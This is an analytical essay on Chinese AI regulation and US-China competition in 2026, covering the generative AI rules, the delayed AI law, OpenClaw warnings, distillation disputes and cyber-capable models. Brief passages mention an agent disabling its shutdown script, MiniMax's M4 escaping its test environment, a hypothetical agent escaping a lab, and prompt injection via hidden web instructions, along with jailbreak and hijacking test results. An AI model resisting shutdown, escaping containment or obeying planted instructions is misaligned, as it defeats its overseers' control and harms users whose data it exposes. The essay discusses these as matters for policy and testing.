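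The order worked, at least formally. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had ended its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced its return to independent operation in August and told users it would delete some data from the period of the deal. Returning shares and deleting files does not remove what Meta's engineers learned during the months when the teams worked together.

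The ban kept Meta from owning Manus but did not change how the company's agent responds when a user tells it to stop. It also made investing in Chinese start-ups riskier, because foreign buyers now have to consider that Beijing could reverse a completed purchase. If investors expect fewer buyers, they may offer founders less early funding, which would also reduce China's AI capability.

### Travel limits on AI staff

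A Chinese engineer can take knowledge abroad without moving a company or copying a file. Someone who has spent a year fixing failed training runs knows which methods wasted time, and an export licence for model weights does not cover that knowledge.

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. China already had such limits for nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but applying them to employees of private AI firms was new.

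These approvals rested on unpublished government instructions. State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September, added a public legal basis for some restrictions. It allows the authorities to impose exit bans on citizens who are likely to endanger China's "industrial or technological security" or who have broken the rules on technology imports and exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC (2026) notes that an exit ban no longer requires a breach of a specific export law.

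The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval, though it connects travel with technology export control. Later that month, however, Bloomberg reported that officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), relaying the report, says the list will probably grow and that it is unclear whether the same standard applies to every family.

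The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the security grounds were vague and that outsiders would have to wait for actual cases to learn how officials used them. The vagueness may make the limits more effective in the short run, because an engineer who doesn't know what counts as endangering technological security may cancel a trip that officials would have approved.

Keeping researchers in China also adds to the loss of capability, because they miss conferences, informal conversations and chances to recruit, including at meetings about how to keep AI systems under human control. A Bloomberg report relayed by Internetua (2026) suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. The limits apply to people whom the state has already identified as important, so a talented student who expects to become one of them has a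 reason to leave before that happens.

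## When control and growth have conflicted inside China, which has given way?

The travel limits on AI staff show that Chinese officials sometimes accept slower progress for the sake of control, but they have also made the opposite choice. In three conflicts since 2023, they relaxed or postponed general duties that would have burdened most AI developers, while keeping control over political content and the software in state offices. A binding duty to keep AI systems under control has been delayed longest, because the general AI law that could have created it is still only planned.

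### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. By July it had rewritten much of the draft. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of outputs | Output must be true and accurate; providers must prevent false information | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy; the ban covers "false and harmful" information |
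| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Correcting faults | Filter the content and retrain the model within three months | Remove the content and correct the model; no fixed deadline |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Public services only; research and internal use explicitly excluded |
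| Safety assessment before launch | Every public service | Services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fine; warnings, orders to correct, suspension |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

The final text was easier on companies in every row except the last. It also added promises of help. Asia Society notes that Article 6 encourages the sharing of computing resources, wider access to public data and the use of secure chips.

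Dropping the guarantee of truth is weak evidence that growth had priority, because no language model could have met that requirement. Keeping it would have forced the CAC to ignore its own rule or close the industry. Dropping the three-month deadline is better evidence, because companies could have met it at extra expense. Suppose a chatbot gave a banned account of a historical event in May. Under the draft, its maker would have had to retrain the model by August to prevent a repeat, even if the next version was due in November. Under the final text, the company must still act promptly, but it can use a filter until it corrects the model in the November version. Asia Society points out that the deadline would also have forced companies to keep repairing old models.

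Academics and companies pressed for these changes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, academics held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments, and many of their suggestions appeared in the final text. Large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had the most at stake, since it had released its Ernie Bot to invited users only a month before the draft came out.

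The weak economy helped their case. Growth had fallen to about 3 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the rules with a saying common in party circles that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. With that argument, officials could relax a security rule without appearing to care less about security.

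The signatures on the final text also suggest that economic concerns gained influence. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the NDRC, the economic planner, signed the final version second of seven bodies. The Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a sign of influence, because such rankings affect budgets and careers. The NDRC was also promoting a procedure that required agencies to assess the economic effects of new regulations before issuing them.

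The CAC may instead have asked for more than it wanted, expecting to bargain. The texts cannot rule this out. But the final version follows the scholars' published proposals closely enough to suggest that the consultation changed officials' minds on at least some points.

The CAC gave up much less on political content. It kept the requirement on socialist values and the filing procedure, and TC260 then wrote detailed tests for them. The CAC could be more flexible about occasional failures because a chatbot answers one person at a time. As the Carnegie Endowment observes, a forbidden answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen threatens the party's control of information far less than a social media post shared by millions.

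### The general AI law

In 2023 a national AI law looked likely. The State Council's legislative plan that June included preparing a draft for the legislature, according to Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023). Sheehan expected China to build up to the law through narrower rules, and compared its potential importance with the European Union's AI Act. Asia Society's sources thought a first draft might appear in late 2024.

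The law then slipped, and its description changed several times.

| Date | Official text or statement | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council legislative plan | A draft AI Law to submit to the legislature |
| May 2024 | State Council legislative plan | The same |
| May 2025 | State Council legislative plan | Legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI; no named draft |
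| May 2026 | State Council legislative plan | Faster "comprehensive legislation" on healthy development |
| July 2026 | NDRC spokesperson | A faster legislative process for the AI Law |
| November 2026 | NDRC press conference | Faster "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation |

The 2024 legislative plan listed the draft AI law among the bills in preparation, according to the National Law Review. The 2025 plan left it out, as Zhang Linghan noted in a *Legal Daily* commentary that May, according to Geopolitechs. Some members of the legislature still proposed a law in June 2025 that would classify AI risks and set out legal duties for each stage of a system's life, HSF Kramer reports.

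That October the legislature passed a much smaller measure, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that added one article on AI, effective January 2026. The article's main paragraph, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the state five tasks. Three are about development: supporting basic research and key technologies, building up training data and computing power, and promoting the use of AI. The other two are improving ethical norms and improving risk monitoring.

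The law professor Zou Xuegeng defends this mixture in an article that Cowhig also translates. Zou writes that the law neither treats AI simply as a danger to contain nor exempts it from regulation, and that it writes the principle of equal emphasis into statute. The amendment's AI provision puts its duties on the state, but elsewhere in the amendment legislators raised the maximum fines for serious network security failures, so they were willing to burden companies where they had already agreed on the duties.

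Work on a general AI law picked up again in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation that would ensure both development and security, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Two plans followed on 11 May, both quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The State Council wanted to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would have to pass the law, was less urgent. It asked the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said the timing of any debate would depend on circumstances.

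The cabinet also planned narrower legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The programme therefore includes control over supply as well as over how AI companies behave.

The November 2026 reports stem from an NDRC press conference on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation during the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) adds that the law is meant to be the main framework for other AI rules. Wang gave no date for a draft.

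Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of an AI system, according to Xinhua's *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展* (2026). This could matter a great deal for control, because the standards would have to cover models still in the laboratory, and the 2023 rule excludes research and development. Their effect would depend on whether the authorities made them mandatory.

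Other parts of the announcement were meant to help companies. The NDRC wants regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies can test new products with some protection from the usual rules. It also wants agencies to recognise one another's findings, which could save a company from repeating the same test for several regulators.

The harms Wang described in most detail were familiar. China National Radio's *“十五五”培育壮大新动能* (2026) lists job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private information and emotional dependence on AI. A law based on that list would protect many people but might do little about a model that disables its own shutdown script.

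Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session without passing an AI law. It had adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee usually meets every two months and reads a new bill three times, so even a draft submitted by the State Council in December 2026 would normally reach a final vote in about April 2027. The present legislature's term ends in March 2028, so a law before then is possible but far from certain.

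The delay may mean that growth won. The Carnegie Endowment connects it with the government's turn towards development after ChatGPT. Companies avoided the requirements in an early model law drafted by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. The draft would have created a national AI regulator and required licences for a list of high-risk uses, but no such licence exists.

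But officials had other reasons to wait before passing a general AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the same academy, told Legal Daily that China had deliberately begun with small, quick and flexible rules. A general law written in 2023 would have been mostly about chatbots and might have needed rewriting once agents arrived. Waiting also lets local governments try ideas out first. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI legislation as scouting the way for national safety rules.

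A general law could even favour growth. The NDRC, which has spoken in favour of one most often this year, is responsible for economic planning, and the experts Legal Daily interviewed wanted the law to give prominence to encouraging innovation. Clear liability rules would help companies that are reluctant to sell AI agents because they cannot predict how courts would rule. The lack of a law has delayed duties on developers, but adopting one would not necessarily put control ahead of growth.

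### AI Plus and OpenClaw

Officials had less time to think about agents. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan does not define how to measure adoption, so a phone with an unused assistant might count.

In March 2026 the government's annual work report called for faster use of agents and large-scale commercial AI, according to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026). OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, was then the most popular agent in China. It runs on a user's own computer and connects a language model to files, email and messaging apps. Users can add "skills", small plug-ins written by other people. Chinese users called setting it up "raising a lobster", after its logo.

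Local governments saw a chance to attract start-ups. Two days after the work report, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", whose founders use agents in place of staff. The measures included free help with installation, grants of up to 2 million yuan and equity investment of up to 10 million yuan. A high-tech zone in Wuxi proposed up to 5 million yuan for industrial uses.

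Central bodies were already worried about OpenClaw's security. In early February, a vulnerability platform under MIIT had warned that badly configured copies exposed users to attacks and data leaks. On 10 March, the national computer emergency centre, which works under the CAC, issued a broader warning that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent reveal passwords, that the agent could misinterpret a request and delete important emails, and that some plug-ins were malicious.

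The next day Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some employees had to report copies they had already installed. The notices varied, and at least one workplace required prior approval rather than banning the program.

So within a week, one part of the state was offering money for software that another part was removing from its computers. The simplest explanation is that the officials are judged on different outcomes. A district leader in Shenzhen benefits if a start-up succeeds, and will probably not be blamed if an agent leaks a bank's customer records in Beijing. A security official would be blamed for the leak but would get no credit for the start-up.

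There may be no conflict here. A government can support a new industry and still keep immature software away from tax records. Some American technology companies, including Meta, had also reportedly told staff to keep OpenClaw off their work computers. Later in March, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using the program safely, which would have made little sense if the aim had been to eliminate it.

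The bans need not cost the government its adoption target either. If they excluded a tenth of all potential users from every kind of agent, the rest would need an adoption rate of

70 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 78 per cent

to reach 70 per cent overall. In reality the loss would be much smaller, because the notices concerned one program on certain computers, and the same employees could still use a smart device at home.

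Growth prevailed over control nearly everywhere except where a leak would hurt the state most. National rules came later, starting in May with guidelines on agents that carried no penalties. MIIT extended its access rules for devices to pre-installed agents only in November. For most of the year, small businesses that gave OpenClaw access to their accounts had warnings but no agent-specific rule to protect them. At the November press conference where it promised a law, the NDRC also said it would continue to use practical applications to drive innovation, beginning with jobs such as mining, work at height and disaster relief.

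### Do China's AI rules follow a cycle?

There are two theories about when Chinese regulators tighten and when they relax. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Scott Singer argued that it depends on how confident leaders are in Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. In their view, leaders feel able to impose control when both are strong, and loosen the rules to help companies catch up when both are weak.

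| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth around 6.5 per cent | Light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High | Rebound to 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies and first binding algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Weak | Looser |
| Since early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Still weak | Uncertain |

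The theory fits the 2023 rules well but is weaker for the first period, when growth was strong, confidence was lower and regulation was light. Sheehan and Singer call 2025 the first time since 2017 that growth and confidence moved in opposite directions, but their account of the first period suggests that the two already differed then. If so, confidence may matter more than growth. A simpler explanation for the light rules of 2017 is that few people yet used the kinds of AI that officials would later worry about.

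The theory predicts a struggle in 2026, because confidence was high but the economic outlook was more doubtful. In July, the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, cited open Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters and over 10 billion downloads of domestic models worldwide, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The government, however, had lowered its growth target to between 4.5 and 5 per cent. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 per cent a year, but that another NDRC official admitted the wider economy still faced difficulties after a dip in April.

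Rules tightened and loosened at the same time, so in that sense the struggle did happen. The CAC's campaign against AI misuse reached far more products than the year before, and the authorities added ethics reviews, export registration and limits on travel. Meanwhile, filings sped up, companies kept publishing model weights, and the general law was still not enacted. But a theory that predicts pressure in both directions is hard to disprove, because almost any mix of decisions would fit it.

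Sheehan and Singer also forecast, more specifically, that a better economy would make leaders more willing to impose control. Control increased in 2026 without a clear recovery, which again suggests that growth matters less than confidence. Confidence best explains the export and travel limits, because a government has more reason to restrict technology it believes others want. It explains the warnings about OpenClaw less well. Officials issued those because the program could delete people's email, and they would have had the same reason to worry if Chinese models had been two years behind.

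Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, puts more weight on how officials respond to signals from above. In *High Wire* (2024), a book on the regulation of China's technology companies, Zhang describes a sequence that can repeat:

1. The top leadership wants growth, so agencies hesitate to enforce rules against the companies that provide it.
2. Problems build up until a scandal or public anger reaches the leadership.
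3. The leadership signals a change, and agencies compete to show that they are acting on it.
4. They go too far, investors and companies suffer, and the leadership calls for restraint.

The crackdown that began in 2020 is the main example. The authorities stopped the share offering of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. They also destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. By 2022 officials were trying to restore investors' confidence.

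On Zhang's account, agencies will be lenient towards AI companies while leaders promote AI Plus, but a visible accident could end this leniency suddenly. The first part of this prediction fits 2026 fairly well, because the leading developers got their filings quickly and regulators aimed most of their enforcement at illegal content and minor products. The OpenClaw episode resembles the full sequence on a small scale, since a rush to promote the program was followed by a rush to remove it. But by early December there had been no crackdown on AI companies comparable to the one of 2020 to 2022.

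That is only weak evidence against Zhang, because the accident that would start such a crackdown had not happened either. The two theories' predictions would differ most clearly if a Chinese AI agent emptied thousands of bank accounts during an economic slump. Sheehan and Singer's theory implies that the government would show some restraint because it would need the industry's growth, while Zhang's implies that agencies would rush to act against every kind of agent, including those that had caused no harm.

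## Does competition with the United States weaken the goal of control?

Competition with the United States has probably weakened some Chinese safeguards, but it has also led officials to add new controls. People who expect it to weaken control overall usually reason in three steps:

1. Chinese models trail the best American ones.
2. Chinese leaders see falling behind as a security risk in itself.
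3. Officials and companies will therefore drop safeguards that slow development.

The first two premises are largely true, but the third does not follow from them, because many safeguards take little time and a badly controlled model is also a security risk.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four months to 14. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had about 154 points and the best Chinese models about 145. Since September 2024 the top score had risen by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI found, so a gap of nine points is worth

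9 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 8 months.

Measurements from 2026 are similar. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. CAISI is not a neutral body, but its figures are close to Epoch's. In Epoch AI's newer comparison, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

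Other measures suggest that China has almost caught up. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports about 3 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), citing Bloomberg Intelligence, reports 6 per cent in June. These percentages depend heavily on which tests they include, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show.

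| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Repairing real software (public) | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (public) | 39% | 71% | 66% |

All three models score near the maximum on the science questions, so that test can no longer distinguish them well. The third test is harder, and no developer could have trained on its questions. Rankings based on users' preferences can differ from the test results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July at building web pages and other front-end code.

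Six months is a reasonable estimate of the approximate gap in mid-2026. None of these measurements includes MiniMax's M4, which came out in December.

### Is falling behind a security risk?

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's civilian intelligence service, addressed this question in an article for the CAC's journal in September 2026. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers. He says innovation should be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that his list of six major AI risks includes American technology controls and alleged monopolies. Chen therefore treats dependence on foreign AI as a danger.

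But the first risk Chen raises is political. Chen writes that hostile groups can use generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. Better Chinese models would increase this risk, because people who want to spread rumours could download them. Chen also warns about espionage, data leaks and the use of algorithms in "social governance".

According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up soon. He does not conclude that China should relax its safeguards to catch up. A security ministry would gain influence from such a system, so officials responsible for growth may draw a different conclusion from the same rivalry.

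### Do officials drop safeguards to catch up?

A government that cares about both speed and safety has a reason to drop a safeguard when the time it saves is worth more than the harm the safeguard would prevent. Much therefore depends on how long the safeguard takes. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of outside testing, the delay was worth

14 points × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.5 points

on Epoch's index, compared with a gap of about eight. Even that overstates the cost, because Z.ai's engineers could work on the next model in the meantime. Stopping all development for six months would cost seven points and nearly double the gap. The racing argument is therefore strong against a long pause that only China observes, and weak against most safety tests.

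Dropping tests would also do little to fix China's main handicap, its limited computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The best evidence for the third premise comes from 2023, when the CAC softened its draft rule on generative AI after ChatGPT had shaken confidence in Chinese technology. But in 2026 China was still behind the United States, and the authorities added ethics reviews, export registration and travel limits. The travel limits probably slow research, and officials accepted that slowdown partly because of the rivalry.

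Most of the controls that the rivalry encouraged are meant to keep technology and people from reaching competitors. The rivalry has done less to strengthen control over AI systems themselves, which still rests mostly on non-binding texts. If competition weakens this kind of control, it may do so mainly by discouraging officials from making rules binding, which is harder to observe than a repeal.

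Chinese companies also race each other. Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, according to CAISI. DeepSeek took the lead the following spring, and Z.ai probably overtook it in June. Investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at $65 billion by mid-July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. A company with that valuation has a strong reason to release its next model before Moonshot does, and it would still have that reason if American companies slowed down.

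### The demand for a Chinese Mythos

Cyber capability is the hardest case, because Chinese officials want it for defence but fear its spread. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations can now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, link them into a route through a network and carry out complex attacks automatically. Chen saw serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

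Chinese companies responded by trying to develop their own versions of Mythos, AsiaOne reports. Security firms and leading state universities have been building autonomous AI agents and training specialists to work with them, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026).

A model that helps a Chinese bank's defenders find flaws can also help a thief, or a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights. The thief does not need great skill. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to automate its search for vulnerabilities. The group found several flaws in a major security product that its maker did not know about, and two of its members were apparently undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Students with a Chinese model of similar ability could do the same to a Chinese product.

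Other governments cannot easily tell whether China wants such a model for defence. Chen did not discuss China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Martin mentions leaked documents that appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese AI release. The magazine that published a Chinese translation of its report (2026) told readers that such "security threats" serve to justify suppressing China. Each side can thus read the other's precautions as preparations for attack and expand its own capabilities in response.

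In this case the race has both helped and harmed control. MiniMax's restricted "Cyber" edition of M4 suggests that companies catching up may also copy the leader's precautions. But a laboratory hurrying to match Mythos has to contain such a model with little experience of doing so, and M4 got out of its test environment.

### Distillation and independence

Some Chinese companies may be catching up partly by learning from American models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. In the simplest version, training reduces

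−log p(teacher's answer | question),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. The quantity falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, so an ordinary customer account is enough.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the 40 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. Distillation on this scale cannot replace ordinary training, but it can help a great deal near the end of training, when a model can learn from worked solutions how to apply what it already knows.

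On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and advised American firms on how to stop it. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts say distillation is not the only explanation for China's progress. The Chinese companies have also become more efficient.

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the accusation had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American developers who distil Chinese models. It also accused some American companies of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms.

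The ministry had made a similar case in July, after American officials threatened sanctions. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, it argued that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones and sometimes lead. This is weak evidence against distillation, because a company can distil an older American model or use a new one in the last weeks of training. CSET's introduction to its translation of the statement (2026) points out that the ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the ministry could mean that Chinese firms distil models on an ordinary scale and within the law.

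If Chinese developers do rely on the outputs of American models, their own models are only partly "independent and controllable". A finished model meets that standard because it would keep working if Anthropic closed every Chinese account, but the method of improving it may not, since the next version would need new outputs from a stronger model. The ministry's complaint about geographic restrictions suggests that access to American models still matters to Chinese firms. American companies that distil published Chinese models are in a safer position because they hold the weights.

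A student model can also copy its teacher's mistakes, and its developer cannot inspect how the teacher acquired them. If the teacher refuses certain questions, the student has little to copy on those subjects. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did relatively badly at cyberattacks. One possible reason is that American firms block many hacking requests and restrict access to their strongest cyber models. If so, Chinese companies that want an equivalent of Mythos will have to do more of the work themselves.

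### China's response to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. The state-run newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. In December, Amodei argued that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. Global Times replied in a headline that the proposal was about "self-interest, not safety".

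The charge has some logic. If both countries stopped training new models on the same day, the American lead would last as long as the pause did, and Anthropic would keep its position. But a slowdown would also cost Anthropic money, and a company can have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger. The design of the agreement matters more than Amodei's motives. If both countries agreed on a maximum level of capability, Chinese companies could keep developing until they reached it, which would be much less unfair to China.

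Official statements were milder and concerned related subjects. In September, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. A month earlier, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, although Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments.

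Some Chinese scientists share the concern behind the American calls. Liu Wei, the Beijing laboratory head who welcomed the new limits on releases, told Ma that growing capabilities must come with constraints, but also accused Amodei's side of using safety in a zero-sum contest. Others had gone further before the 2026 dispute, and Anthropic's commercial interests cannot explain their position. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in proposing red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang also signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

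### What the two governments have agreed

China and the United States have agreed on some forms of human control over AI systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement, which includes no inspections, was relatively easy to accept because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine and neither had to slow its AI industry.

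In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and broke into a power company in Guangdong, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. A quick call could explain what had happened and help the company stop the agent. The July break-in at Hugging Face makes such a case plausible. The channel works only if the laboratory notices the escape and its government is willing to admit it.

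John Quelch of Duke Kunshan University, a joint Chinese-American university, told Ma that the countries could also cooperate on risk assessment, model testing and technical standards. Joint testing would be more demanding because each side would learn something about the other's best models. The distillation dispute has made joint testing harder. In one paragraph of its September reply, the Ministry of Commerce both offered constructive talks on AI and threatened retaliation.

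China has more influence in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. The organization's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. It could spread safety standards to countries that lack their own testing bodies, and it will probably also spread Chinese technology. It cannot resolve the competition to build the most advanced AI unless the United States takes part.

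So far the two governments have cooperated where control slows neither of them much. This fits the argument that racing weakens control, but cautious governments also often begin cooperating this way.

### Can control help Chinese companies compete?

Some people argue that control and competitiveness don't necessarily conflict. A hospital or foreign bank is more likely to buy an AI agent if it can trust the agent to follow instructions and protect its data. Competition would then encourage developers to make their agents safer.

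Independent tests give this view limited support. In 2025, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models surged anyway, so many developers evidently cared more about price, performance or being able to run a model themselves than about security.

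The 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were better, though CAISI's tests were not identical.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Result | Who is mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known attacks that hijack agents | None succeeded | The customer |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | Resisted longer than other open models, but less than American closed ones | The customer |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak | Other people |
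| Building working attacks, with no stated bad purpose | Refused none of 10 tasks | Other people |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones | Other people |

GLM-5.2 did best where a failure would hurt the customer. A company that gives an agent access to its email has good reason to pay for protection against hijacking, but it gains nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. This pattern is what one would expect if the market rewards some safeguards much more than others. It is not perfect, since GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and results from one model are not enough to establish what customers demand.

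A company can even lose business because its model refuses requests. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job, according to The Straits Times. A defender investigating an attack asks many of the same questions as an attacker. If Z.ai made its model refuse more of these questions, it might lose Hugging Face to Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 attempted every attack in the joint British and American tests.

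Chinese regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the same safeguards of every developer in the country, so that no company would lose domestic customers for being careful. Foreign customers could still choose a less restricted model from elsewhere, and anyone with the weights could remove the refusals. Competition is therefore likely to improve protection against hijacked agents without much help from the state, but not protection against misuse that harms outsiders.
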